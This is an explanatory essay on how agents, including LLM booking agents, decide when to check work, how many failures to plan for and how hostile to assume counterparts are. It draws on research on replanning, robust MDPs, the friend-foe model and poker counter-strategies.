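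The program computed upper and lower bounds on that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. On a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds and was roughly 0.25 after 72 seconds. If the threshold is 0.6 and the bounds are 0.7 and 0.95, the program should recommend the ventilator at once, because a more exact figure wouldn't change the decision. Horvitz and colleagues found in sample cases that both bounds could fall on the same side of the threshold well before the calculation finished. They also warned that working out the value of more computation can take significant time.

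### Thinking about how long to think

That warning leads to an old objection. If an agent should think only when thinking is worth the effort, it must first think about whether it is. This also takes effort, so the agent should consider whether that is worthwhile, and so on without end. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could choose a sum straight away, first choose a method for choosing the sum, or first choose a way to choose the method. Each description of the problem seems more complete than the last, but harder for a person with limited time to solve.

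Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, reply that designers should stop asking for the best decision, or the best thinking before each decision, and ask for the best program. An agent has *bounded optimality* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the situations the agent will meet. In symbols, with M the machine, 𝓛 the set of programs it can run, E the range of situations and V the average result, the best program is

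l* = argmax over l in 𝓛 of V(l, M, E)

V already includes all the time a program spends, even the time it spends deciding what to think about, so that time doesn't need to be counted again at a higher level. The definition also always has a solution because, as Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*, a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others.

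Their example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must drop each letter in a bin before the next one arrives. It has three reading procedures. One takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time, another takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. Running only the most accurate procedure succeeds 21% of the time, because the next letter usually arrives before that procedure finishes. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, and using the best answer available when time runs out, succeeds 25% of the time.

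The machine's designer decides in advance how long it should compute, using an algorithm that finds the best sequence of procedures for any known pattern of arrivals, so the machine spends no time on that decision. In a simulation with 40 procedures and letters arriving about every 10 seconds, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware. An LLM agent's designer can similarly fix a rule such as "confirm the dates of every nonrefundable booking", which takes the agent almost no effort to apply.

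The reply ends the regress for the agent, but the designer still has to find the program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian constructed the best one only for very simple agents. Designers also have limited time, so they face a version of the original problem, although the work they put into solving it can benefit every booking the agent will ever make. The mail sorter's designer also has to know how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian's methods for learning from experience need an environment that stays the same. They acknowledge that this requirement is "too restrictive", partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later.

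A good rule can also lead to a bad decision. Thorstad describes a shopper who books the first hotel room that meets a few fixed standards, and so passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles from the conference and the limit was five. The rule may be a sensible way to choose hotels, but Thorstad thinks this does not make the booking sensible, and that people should judge the two separately. Similarly, if an agent rightly skips a check and the booking turns out badly, its owner has good reason to fix the booking but no reason yet to change the rule.

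### When nobody knows how often a counterpart fails

An agent rarely knows q, but it can often decide whether to check without knowing it. By the basic rule, a check is worth its cost when q > c/(d·L), so a $1 check on the $500 room is worth making if more than about one booking in 450 is wrong. Few people would trust a booking site they had never used to have an error rate below that. For the $20 ticket, the break-even rate is one in 18, and most established ticket sellers probably make errors less often than that.

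A tool may also have broken without anyone noticing. Suppose a service normally errs once in a thousand times, but there is a 5% chance that it has degraded and now errs one time in five. For a single decision, the agent can use the average error rate of about 1.1%, almost all of which comes from the chance that the service has degraded. That rate is high enough to justify checking the room but not the museum ticket. Over many decisions, each check also gives the agent evidence of how reliable the tool is, which is one reason to check a new partner more often than a familiar one.

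LLM agents have to estimate these probabilities and then act on them sensibly, and researchers have begun to study the two skills separately. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a game in which bags may contain a prize, and a model can look inside one or guess and finish. Each look shrinks the prize by a fixed factor. If exactly one of two bags holds the prize, and the more likely bag has a 60% chance, one look reveals where the prize is, so looking is better than guessing immediately if the prize keeps more than 60% of its value. In the version of the game that uses the paper's method, the model receives the probabilities at the start and only has to weigh them against the value lost by looking.

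The models of 2025 had difficulty keeping track of costs. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on travel-planning tasks in which every tool had a price and several sequences of tools led to the answer. GPT-5 did best, choosing the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of the five-step tasks, but it did so in less than 75% of the hardest tasks and about 35% of tasks where prices changed partway through. Newer models may do better, but a designer can avoid much of the problem by asking the model only for estimates of q and L and having ordinary code multiply them.

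An agent can't safely rely on any estimate of q when a counterpart chooses when to fail. Suppose the agent estimates q at one in a thousand and has a $1 check that catches 90% of errors. If it follows the rule, it will never check a purchase below about $1,100. A seller who works this out can deliver perfectly on small orders and cheat on the first $1,000 one. The seller can also lower d by choosing the kind of cheating that the check is worst at catching. Thorstad notes that even the conclusion about the hotel shopper might change if the website were designed to exploit people who shop that way.

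Random spot checks work better against such a seller than a fixed threshold. Suppose the seller gains G from cheating unnoticed and loses P if caught, and the agent checks a share p of purchases. Cheating stops paying when

p·d ≥ G / (G + P)

If the seller would gain $50 by overcharging but lose $450 in penalties and future business if caught, and d is 0.9, the agent needs to check only one purchase in nine to deter this, at an average cost of about 11 cents per purchase. This works only if the seller cannot predict which purchases the agent will check and would lose more than the $50 if caught. If the seller only has to return the $50, P is zero, and even checking every purchase will not deter cheating unless the check never misses. The agent should then expect the overcharge and check every time, since each check saves $45 on average and costs $1.

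## Choosing how many failures to plan for in advance

When a check shows that a booking has gone wrong, the agent has to respond. It can work out its response in advance, which takes planning time even if nothing fails. Or it can act on a simple plan and make a new one when something unexpected happens. In 2004, a program that used this second approach, called *replanning*, won a competition against programs that took the odds into account.

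The puzzles in the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition involved unreliable actions, such as a hand that sometimes dropped the blocks it was stacking or delivery trucks that occasionally drove to the wrong city. Each program had 15 minutes to attempt a puzzle up to 30 times. Most entries treated the puzzles as Markov decision processes (MDPs) and weighted outcomes by their probability, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities.

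*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes how the program first rewrote the puzzle so that every action had only its most likely outcome. The program gave this version to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, and carried out the resulting plan. Whenever an action had an unexpected result, the program called FF again from the new position, until it reached the goal.

FF-Replan succeeded partly because it was fast. On the largest delivery puzzle, it succeeded in all 30 attempts, and the only other entries that succeeded even once relied on hints written by people. The puzzles also suited it, because a dropped block lands on the table, where the hand can pick it up again. If the hand drops a block on one try in four, each block takes 1.33 tries on average, and planning for the drop in advance wouldn't reduce that. It also wouldn't change the first move, so it has no value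 by Russell and Wefald's formula. Yoon and colleagues acknowledged the program's "strawman nature" and said that most of the competition's puzzles did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

### Dead ends

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when a planner like FF-Replan does worse than one that keeps the probabilities. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), restates their conditions in plain language. The agent must have more than one way to reach the goal and some control over which one it takes. One choice must be more likely than another to lead to a *dead end*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Both choices must also leave some chance of success, since even a simple planner would avoid a hopeless one.

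In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action ignores that risk and chooses the climb, and replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

One possible fix is to keep every outcome but penalize plans that rely on unlikely ones, with a penalty of −log p for an outcome of probability p. Calling for help then has a penalty of 0 and a safe climb has a penalty of 0.51, so the planner calls for help. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether a failure would be harmless or fatal. Suppose nobody is around to help, and the person can throw a rope at a hook that catches it half the time. The rope has a penalty of 0.69, so the planner would choose the climb, even though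 the person could throw the rope again after a miss.

Two of the puzzles from 2004 show how much dead ends matter. In one, a car can take either of two routes, and only one of them has spare tires along the way. A flat tire without a spare is a dead end, and FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts. Another entry managed all 30, so the risk was avoidable. The second puzzle was similar, except that the driver could pay for roadside assistance, and there FF-Replan succeeded 30 times out of 30. (These counts leave out what it spent on assistance.)

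However, a dead end on the map is not always a problem. When Yoon and colleagues ran a later version of FF-Replan on the tire puzzles from the 2006 competition, it succeeded 82% of the time. Many of those puzzles needed no careful choice of route, and in others the program seems to have been lucky.

Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) report in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* that Little and Thiébaux's paper influenced the puzzles in later competitions, but replanning on a simplified model still proved effective in the 2023 competition.

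It can also waste effort where there is no dead end. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to bring a cup to an office kitchen. The cup is on a desk with 80% probability and near the kitchen with 20%. The robot should look near the kitchen on its way to the desk, but FF-Replan would generally send it straight to the desk and then back again if the cup wasn't there. A planner that allowed for one failure would avoid the extra trip.

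### Planning for the first few failures

*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) presents a method for planning for a limited number of failures. The designer first divides each action's possible outcomes into primary outcomes, which the plan always allows for, and *exceptions*, which it treats as out of the ordinary. The designer then chooses k, the number of exceptions to plan for in advance.

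The planner adds a counter to its description of the situation. The counter starts at k and drops by one whenever an exception occurs. While it is above zero, the planner considers every outcome at its true probability. Once it reaches zero, the planner ignores exceptions and scales up the probabilities of the primary outcomes so they add up to one.

Suppose that a hotel confirms a request 90% of the time, is full 7% of the time and doesn't answer 3% of the time, and that confirmation is the only primary outcome. With k = 1, the agent plans what to do if the first hotel is full or doesn't answer, but in that fallback it assumes that the second hotel will confirm. If "full" is also a primary outcome, the agent gives the second hotel a 93% chance of confirming (0.90/0.97) and a 7% chance of being full, but still assumes that it will answer. With k = 0 and the most likely outcome of each action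 as the only primary one, this is the method that FF-Replan used in 2004.

Small values of k save a great deal of work. In the earlier traffic example, three possible responses at each of 20 steps gave about 3.5 billion courses of events. If one response is primary and at most k of the 20 steps bring an exception, the number is

Σ C(20, i) × 2^i, for i from 0 to k

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i steps go wrong. This gives 1 course of events for k = 0, 41 for k = 1, 801 for k = 2 and 9,921 for k = 3.

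More than k exceptions may occur, so the agent also needs to start replanning before it gets stuck. When the counter reaches zero, the old plan still has a next action ready. While taking that action, the agent resets the counter to k and works out a new plan for every situation the action might lead to. If it finishes planning before the action ends, it loses no time. The weakness of this method is that the agent chose that action on the assumption that nothing more would go wrong.

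An agent with k = 1 can therefore get through ten exceptions on one trip, as long as none of them is a dead end. Exceeding k is less serious than exceeding the bank's limit of f faulty machines, because the agent usually just has to plan again.

### The racetrack experiment

Pineda and Zilberstein tested the method on a simulated race car that had to reach a finish line in as few moves as possible. On each move, the car could change its speed by at most one unit in each of two directions. There was a 10% chance that the car slipped and its speed didn't change, and a 5% chance that the change was off in one direction. The track had 34,897 states, each a combination of position and speed, and the finish line could be in any of three places, G1, G2 and G3. The simplest model assumed that every speed change worked as intended.

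The table compares the full model with reduced models that have one primary outcome. Cost is the expected number of moves. The 2019 paper gives no unit for planning time, but it is almost certainly milliseconds, because *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) lists similar times in that unit for a track of almost the same size.

| Exceptions planned for | G1: cost | G1: planning time (ms) | G3: cost | G3: planning time (ms) |
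|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 19.16 | 1 | 23.83 | 1 |
| k = 1 | 16.42 | 26 | 20.69 | 126 |
| k = 2 | 16.19 | 495 | 20.30 | 1,723 |
| k = 3 | 16.10 | 3,640 | 20.15 | 8,093 |
| Full model | 16.03 | 7,610 | 20.00 | 6,813 |

For G1, ignoring failures makes the trip about 20% longer than necessary. Planning for one failure removes nearly 90% of that excess and takes less than 1% of the time needed to solve the full model. Planning for a second or third failure helps much less. If the car has to wait while the planner works, going from k = 0 to k = 1 shortens the total time as long as a move takes more than about 9 milliseconds, because it saves 2.74 moves and adds 25 milliseconds of planning. Going to k = 2 shortens it only if a move takes more than about 2 seconds, and going to k = 3 only if a move takes more than about 35 seconds.

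For G3, planning for three failures took longer than solving the full model, probably because the planner has to treat the same position and speed as a different state for each value of the counter. With k = 3 there are up to four versions of every state, and the planner leaves out too few possibilities to offset the time the extra states add.

In the 2014 paper, the total was planning time plus driving time, with each move counted as one second. The simplest planner's total also included a penalty for each time it had to stop the car to replan. For the first of the three finish lines, the total was 19.28 with the full model, 18.82 with k = 0 and 14.58 with k = 1. In the 2019 paper, Pineda and Zilberstein also gave planners a fixed amount of time before each move. With 200 milliseconds or less, k = 1 with one primary outcome did best. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per move to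 do about as well.

A more detailed model does not always give a better plan. When the researchers kept k at 0 but treated one kind of slip as a second primary outcome, the cost fell to 18.35 for G1 but rose from 23.83 to 24.09 for G3. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, note that raising k can also make a plan worse in some contrived cases.

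These results come from one kind of problem with mild failures, so they do not show that k = 1 is right for every agent. But they suggest that an agent with little time should plan for one failure before it considers combinations of two or three.

### Assuming that every tire goes flat

The choice of primary outcome can matter more than the choice of k. In another of Little and Thiébaux's problems, a car crosses a triangular network of roads, and each drive to the next town may end in a flat tire. Only some towns have spares, and only one route has a spare at every stop. Pineda and Zilberstein set the chance of a flat at 40%, so the most likely outcome of any drive is no flat. A planner that assumes this outcome takes the shortest route, whether or not it has spares. If that route has six drives and no spares, the car arrives about 8% of the time (0.6^5), since a flat on the last drive doesn't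 matter.

If the planner instead assumes that every drive ends in a flat, it rejects any road where the car would get stuck, which leaves only the safe route. In the 2019 tests, Pineda and Zilberstein ran both planners 50 times on each of ten maps. The pessimistic planner reached the goal every time on the first nine maps and 28 times on the tenth, where it ran out of time. The optimistic planner reached it 30, 10 and 4 times on the first three maps and never on the other seven.

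The pessimistic assumption, that every drive ends in a flat, keeps the problem as simple as the optimistic one because each planner considers only one outcome per drive. It is wrong for 60% of drives, but it is useful because of the route it leads the planner to choose. A designer should therefore judge a default assumption by the plans it produces as well as by how often it comes true.

Pessimism fails in other problems. In a puzzle about air travel, each journey ends with a step that usually fails but can be repeated until it works. One such step succeeds only 1 time in 25. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome finds no plan, because it treats every final step as a failure. The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 failed all 30 attempts at a puzzle of this kind. A later version, which could assume any possible outcome of an action, succeeded in all 30.

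But on three other racetracks, that freedom led to plans with more than twice the cost of the best possible plan. A planner that can assume any possible outcome may never choose to accelerate, relying instead on the small chance that an error will push the car in the right direction.

For some problems, no single assumption works well. In one puzzle, blocks may explode when put down, destroying whatever is underneath. With the best simple assumption and no failures planned for in advance (k = 0), Pineda and Zilberstein's planner succeeded at all on only three of ten versions. With k = 3, it succeeded in 252 of 500 attempts, compared with 187 for the original FF-Replan method.

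Pineda and Zilberstein concluded that no rule of thumb always identifies the right outcome to assume. Their program instead tries every set of simple assumptions on a small version of a problem, then uses the most successful set on larger versions. This took about two minutes at most. The designer of a booking agent could do something similar with a simulated booking site, if the simulation failed in the same ways as the real one.

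### Failures that an agent can undo

A designer who can't run such tests can still ask whether the agent could undo a failure, and how hard that would be. For most of these puzzles, the answer correctly indicates whether to plan for failures in advance. The hand can pick up a dropped block, the race car can correct its speed and the air traveler can try again, so assuming success and replanning works at least tolerably. A car with a flat tire and no spare can't do anything, so its plan has to account for a flat before it sets off. This question won't give an exact value for k, but it shows where planning ahead is most likely to be worth the time.

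An agent that drafts an itinerary in a file for the traveler going to Vienna can assume that each step will work and plan for no failures. If the file fails to save, or the days come out in the wrong order, the agent can write it again in a few seconds.

A hotel payment may be impossible to undo, because the bank may be unable to recall the money and the hotel may refuse a refund. Before it pays, the agent should know what it will do if the service stops responding or the hotel turns out to be full. If it has no plan, it should look for another way to book.

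The test applies to each step separately, since the same tool can take steps that are easy to undo and steps that aren't. Saving a draft is harmless, but overwriting the traveler's only copy of a document may not be, and an agent can't take back a draft once it has emailed it. Some payments are easy to reverse, as when a hotel only places a hold on a card and can release it later.

An agent can often arrange a plan so that the steps it can't undo come last. If it buys a nonrefundable flight first, it may find no room within the remaining budget and have no way to recover. If it first reserves a room with free cancellation, it can still change its mind after seeing the fares, as long as it discovers any problem before the cancellation deadline. Replanning also depends on noticing failures, which LLM agents don't always do. The competition's server sent each program the exact result of every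 action, but a hotel that has recorded the wrong night won't report the mistake.

Sometimes the agent can pay to make a step reversible. Suppose a hotel room costs $500 with no refund or $520 with a full refund. The refundable room costs $20 more if the trip goes ahead, but saves $500 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice if the chance of cancellation is above about 4% (20/520).

Many plans carry some risk of a dead end whatever the agent does. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) studies planners that, in such cases, aim for the highest possible chance of reaching the goal. Taken literally, this aim would justify spending any amount of extra time or resources for a tiny gain in safety.

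In Pineda and Zilberstein's 2014 paper, the car could instead give up at any point for a fixed penalty of 500. With that penalty, reducing the risk of a dead end by one percentage point is worth up to 5 units of extra cost. For a booking agent, the penalty for a dead end should include everything the traveler would lose, which may be much more than the payment.

### What the planner needs to know

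The racetrack planner had the exact probability of a slip because the researchers had written it into the simulation. A booking agent rarely has such a figure, and its list of exceptions may leave out the failure that happens. With k = 1, the agent is prepared for any one of the failures on its list, but it may have no plan for one that is missing, such as a hotel that does not exist. The reversibility test needs less information, because an agent can find out that a bank transfer is final without knowing how often transfers go wrong.

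The simulation also made each slip independent of the one before. On a real trip, a storm may cancel the flight and stop the airport train on the same evening, but a plan with k = 1 covers only one exception. The designer can list the storm as a single exception with both consequences, but only after noticing the connection.

Like any MDP, these models also assume that the chance of each failure does not depend on the agent's plan. That is reasonable for tires, since carrying a spare does not make punctures more likely, but a dishonest seller may notice that an agent is prepared for only one failure and arrange for two.

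## Choosing how hostile to assume a counterpart is

When a seller may plan around an agent's precautions, the agent can use *worst-case planning*. It chooses the plan with the best outcome if everything uncertain turns out as badly as its model allows. The designer still has to decide how bad that can be. An agent that allows for very little harm is easy to cheat, but it may never book a room if it allows for every conceivable harm.

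### The best plan for the worst probabilities

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), each action in each state has one list of probabilities for what happens next. Designers usually estimate these probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the estimates are often far from accurate and that small errors can change which plan is best. A *robust MDP* replaces each list with a set of lists, any of which might be the true one.

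Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, describes the result as a game. The agent chooses a policy, an adversary sees it, and the adversary then picks whichever allowed probabilities hurt the agent most. The adversary is only a device for finding the worst case, and the real cause of the uncertainty may be a shortage of data. Let P(s, a) be the set of allowed lists for action a in state s, r the reward, and V_t(s) the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee from state s at step t. Then

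V_t(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + V_t+1(s′)]

This is the equation for an ordinary MDP with a "min" added, and the agent solves it the same way, by working backwards from the last step.

Suppose a correct booking is worth $200 to the traveler at a guesthouse and $180 at a chain hotel, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Both get about 95% of bookings right, so the guesthouse has the higher expected value, at $190 against $171. But the guesthouse's figure comes from a handful of bookings, so its true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, while the chain's is between 93% and 97%. At the bottom of those ranges, the guesthouse is worth $160 and the chain $167.40, so a planner that assumes the worst case books the chain.

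Both papers build the sets from data. Each set contains every list of probabilities close enough to the estimate, and the designer sets how close by choosing a confidence level, such as 95%. Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate that using these sets adds almost nothing to the computing time. But in Iyengar's early tests, with code that still needed tuning, a problem with 500 states took about 9 seconds instead of 5, and one with 2,000 states took about 650 seconds instead of 136.

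Iyengar also measured how caution affects earnings, using problems in which a program decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty and continue. At 95% confidence, the cautious policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimates were exactly right. If the true probabilities were the worst in the set, it earned more than two and a half times as much as the ordinary one. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The problems were small and randomly generated, so the figures may not apply to hotels.

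Some agents can't list every possible set of probabilities, because the world is too complicated for them to model in full. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a decision theory for such agents. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which a hotel honors its written confirmations, whatever else it does. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected result across the set. This lets it use what it knows about the hotel without guessing the rest, though a hypothesis that leaves a lot open will make it very cautious.

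### One urn or two

The equation for a robust MDP holds only if the adversary's choice at one step does not limit its choices at any other. Iyengar calls this condition *rectangularity*. It lets the agent solve the problem one step at a time, but it can make the adversary stronger than anything in the real world.

Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact color. The chance of red is one in three whatever the mix. But under rectangularity, the adversary can use one mix of blue and green for the first announcement and another for the second, as if there were two urns. If any mix is allowed, the adversary can first assume that all 60 unknown balls are green, which makes the chance of drawing a ball that isn't green one in three. It can then assume that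 all 60 are blue, so the chance that a ball that isn't green is red is also one in three. The chance of red falls to one in nine, which no single urn could produce.

A booking agent can run into the same problem. A rectangular model lets a hotel's honesty depend on whether the agent buys cancellation insurance, though a real hotel would be honest or dishonest either way. In the model, the hotel can be perfectly honest if the agent buys the insurance, making it a waste of money, and dishonest if the agent doesn't.

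Requiring the unknown probabilities to stay the same throughout would fix this, but Nilim and El Ghaoui found that this version "seems to be hard to solve". They instead solved the rectangular version as an approximation, which can overstate the worst-case cost but never understate it. Iyengar thinks rectangularity is often reasonable when a plan has a fixed end, because different steps usually have different sources of uncertainty. It is less suitable when the agent keeps returning to the same situation before anything can have changed.

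### A budget for things going wrong

A planner that assumes the worst of every step at once can be far too cautious, even if its model of each step is sensible. In the extreme, a robot that plans for the worst from every pedestrian may not move at all. Nilim and El Ghaoui similarly warn that policies can be very conservative if a designer gives each probability its own upper and lower limit.

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim replied to this objection with a *budget of uncertainty*. The planner still assumes the worst, but only for a limited number of quantities at a time. The designer sets the limit, and the planner assumes that the quantities that go wrong are the ones that would do the most damage.

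Suppose a trip has ten bookings. The flight might cost $200 more than quoted, the hotel $100 more, and each of eight smaller items $25 more. If each overrun has an independent 10% chance of happening, the average total overrun is $50. The table shows how much the agent should hold in reserve for different budgets, and how often that reserve would be too small.

| Prices that may rise at once | Reserve | Chance that it is too small |
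|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 65% |
| 1 | $200 | 6% |
| 2 | $300 | 0.6% |
| 3 | $325 | 0.2% |
| 10 | $500 | 0% |

Full protection costs $175 more than a budget of three and prevents a shortfall on only about one trip in 500. More than three prices will rise on about 1.3% of trips, but a reserve for three is often still enough because the prices that rise usually don't include all three of the most expensive ones.

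The last column depends on the prices rising independently. If one company sells all ten items, it can raise every price at once, so the agent should use a budget of ten. The budget resembles the limit of f faulty machines in the bank example, and the right value for either depends on what could make several counterparts fail together.

A budget also breaks rectangularity when the plan has several steps, because whatever the adversary uses on the flight is unavailable for the hotel. The planner can handle this by including the remaining budget in its description of the state, much as Pineda and Zilberstein's planner counts exceptions. This works only if the agent can tell when the adversary has used some of the budget.

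Designers can also make an agent more cautious without assuming an adversary. *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pimentel and Brem, 1994) describes a block-stacking planner with a setting that gives more weight to avoiding poor results than to achieving excellent ones. Raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the average score by less than 2%, from 32.06 to 31.50, but reduced the typical spread of scores by about 30%. It also lowered the highest possible score from 51 to 43. This kind of caution helps against bad luck but not against a counterpart that responds to the agent's plan, because the planner still treats the chance of each failure as fixed.

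### From foe to friend

Robust MDPs leave out the possibility that a counterpart is trying to help. If the agent always books morning flights, a traveler's assistant who notices may start holding morning seats for it, while a dishonest seller who notices may raise the price. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) puts helpful and hostile counterparts on a single scale.

They consider a single round in which the agent chooses an action X and its environment, which may be another agent, chooses Z. Each starts with a habitual strategy, Q, and may move to a new one, P, but pays a cost for moving. The quantity at stake is

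J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

Here U is the agent's payoff, E is the expected value, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The agent always tries to maximize J, and α controls how freely it can change its strategy.

If β is positive, the environment acts to increase J and is a friend; if β is negative, it acts to decrease J and is a foe. When β is near zero, the environment keeps to its usual behavior whatever the agent does. As β moves further from zero in either direction, the environment can respond more freely, eventually in almost any way.

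The environment's best response has a simple form:

P(z) ∝ Q(z) × exp(β·U(z))

where U(z) is the payoff the agent can expect if the environment does z, given the agent's strategy. A friend does more of whatever helps the agent, and a foe does less of it. Because β multiplies U, its size depends on the units. The same seller has a β 100 times smaller if the agent counts its payoffs in cents instead of dollars.

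Ortega and Legg's scale is closely related to the robust MDP. The worst-case probabilities that Iyengar derives for a set built with the same divergence have the same form as theirs, with a negative number in place of β. However, the designer of a robust MDP fixes how far the probabilities may move, while Ortega and Legg fix the penalty for moving them, so a foe will move them further when more is at stake.

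Ortega and Legg illustrate the scale with a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two levers. In each round the machine hides a reward of 1 behind one lever, by default the first 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time. One player chooses a lever by flipping a coin each round. Another pulls the first lever 500 times and then the second 500 times, so the machine can predict every pull.

When the predictable player is about to pull the first arm, the chance that the reward is there is

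0.4 × exp(β) / (0.4 × exp(β) + 0.6)

With β = 1, that is 0.64. Swapping 0.4 and 0.6 in the formula gives 0.80 for the second arm. The average is 0.72. The table gives the results for all four machines.

| β | Kind of machine | First arm | Second arm | Predictable player's average | Coin-flipper's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Indifferent | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
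| −1 | Hostile | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| −2 | Very hostile | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Both players pull each arm about half the time, so they differ only in how predictable they are. Being predictable helps a player when the machine is friendly and hurts when it is hostile. The coin-flipper earns 0.50 from every machine, because a machine that can't predict the next pull can't help or hurt the player by moving the reward.

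Flipping a coin is therefore safe, but a player who always pulls the second arm earns more from the friendly machine (0.80) and the indifferent one (0.60). That player's average falls to 0.50, the same as flipping a coin, when β = ln(2/3), or about −0.4. If the machine is less hostile than that, always pulling the second arm is better. To choose between these two strategies, the agent only needs to know whether β is above or below −0.4.

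An agent that is too suspicious of a friendly counterpart can also choose the wrong option. In another of Ortega and Legg's experiments, a machine had four arms, and the arm with the highest average payout was also the most consistent. That arm was the best choice when the machine was indifferent. When the machine was friendly enough, the agent did better with an arm whose payouts were lower on average but more variable, because the machine could more easily shift them upwards. Similarly, a traveler with a helpful hotel manager might do well to choose the room type with the most scope for an upgrade.

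### Three rooms with two boxes

A year earlier, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had tested whether learning programs could adapt to friends and foes. An agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward there. In another, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. In the third, the reward is placed at random. The agent should stick to one box in the friend's room and choose unpredictably in the foe's.

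The researchers trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. A2C learned to choose partly at random and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. Rainbow did well with the friend and, in most runs, in the neutral room.

Like many learning programs, Rainbow sometimes made random moves during training in order to explore. In the foe's room, it learned to walk into a wall and stay there until one of these moves sent it left or right, which made its choice of box hard to predict. This worked reasonably well at first, but its results became poor once the training schedule had gradually cut random moves to 1% of the total.

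These algorithms are old and the test was very small, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but newer systems could fail in the same way as Rainbow. An agent may be hard to predict during testing only because of a setting that its designers later change. For example, an LLM agent that gives varied answers in tests may become predictable to a seller once its operator turns down the randomness in its output.

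Leike and colleagues also trained each agent separately in each room, so it never had to work out which kind of counterpart it was facing. An agent on the web may have to work this out when a helpful seller and a dishonest one have identical pages.

### Betting on a model of the opponent

An agent can compromise between assuming the worst about a counterpart and trusting its estimate of how the counterpart will behave. Poker researchers needed a way to do this because a program that plays perfectly safe poker wins little from weak opponents, while one that targets a particular weakness can lose heavily to opponents who don't have it.

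Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how bad this can get in two-player Texas Hold'em. They observed seven poker programs, typically for millions of hands, and built an approximate *best response* to each, meaning the strategy that wins the most if the model of the opponent is right. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who folds every hand loses 750.)

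The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 per hand against it. But the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, one of them by 557. A strategy designed to be safe against any opponent beat all seven programs, though by only 17 to 123 per hand. It won 93 against A60, less than a twentieth of what the best response to A60 won.

Their compromise is the *restricted Nash response*. The designer chooses a probability p and sets up a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play any way it likes. The agent can't see which is happening, so it looks for the best strategy against this mixture, assuming the opponent also makes the best use of its freedom. With p = 1 the agent trusts the model completely, and with p = 0 it ignores the model and plays safe.

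Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes, one of which holds a reward worth 1. The agent's model of its opponent predicts that the reward will be in the second box 60% of the time, while an unrestricted opponent always puts it where the agent is less likely to look. Always opening the second box earns an average of 0.60 if the model is right, but nothing against the unrestricted opponent. Flipping a coin earns an average of 0.50 against both. Compared with flipping a coin, trusting the model therefore gains 0.10 or loses 0.50, so it is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the model is right, is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the model predicts the second box 80% of the time, trusting it gains 0.30, and the threshold falls to 62.5%.

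With only two boxes, the agent switches abruptly from one strategy to the other. Poker has many more decisions, so an agent can trust the model in some of them and play safe in others. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small amount of winnings against the modeled opponent greatly reduced what a perfect opponent could win from the agent. They also proved that, for any p above zero, no strategy that risks as little against a perfect opponent can win more against the modeled one than the strategy their method produces.

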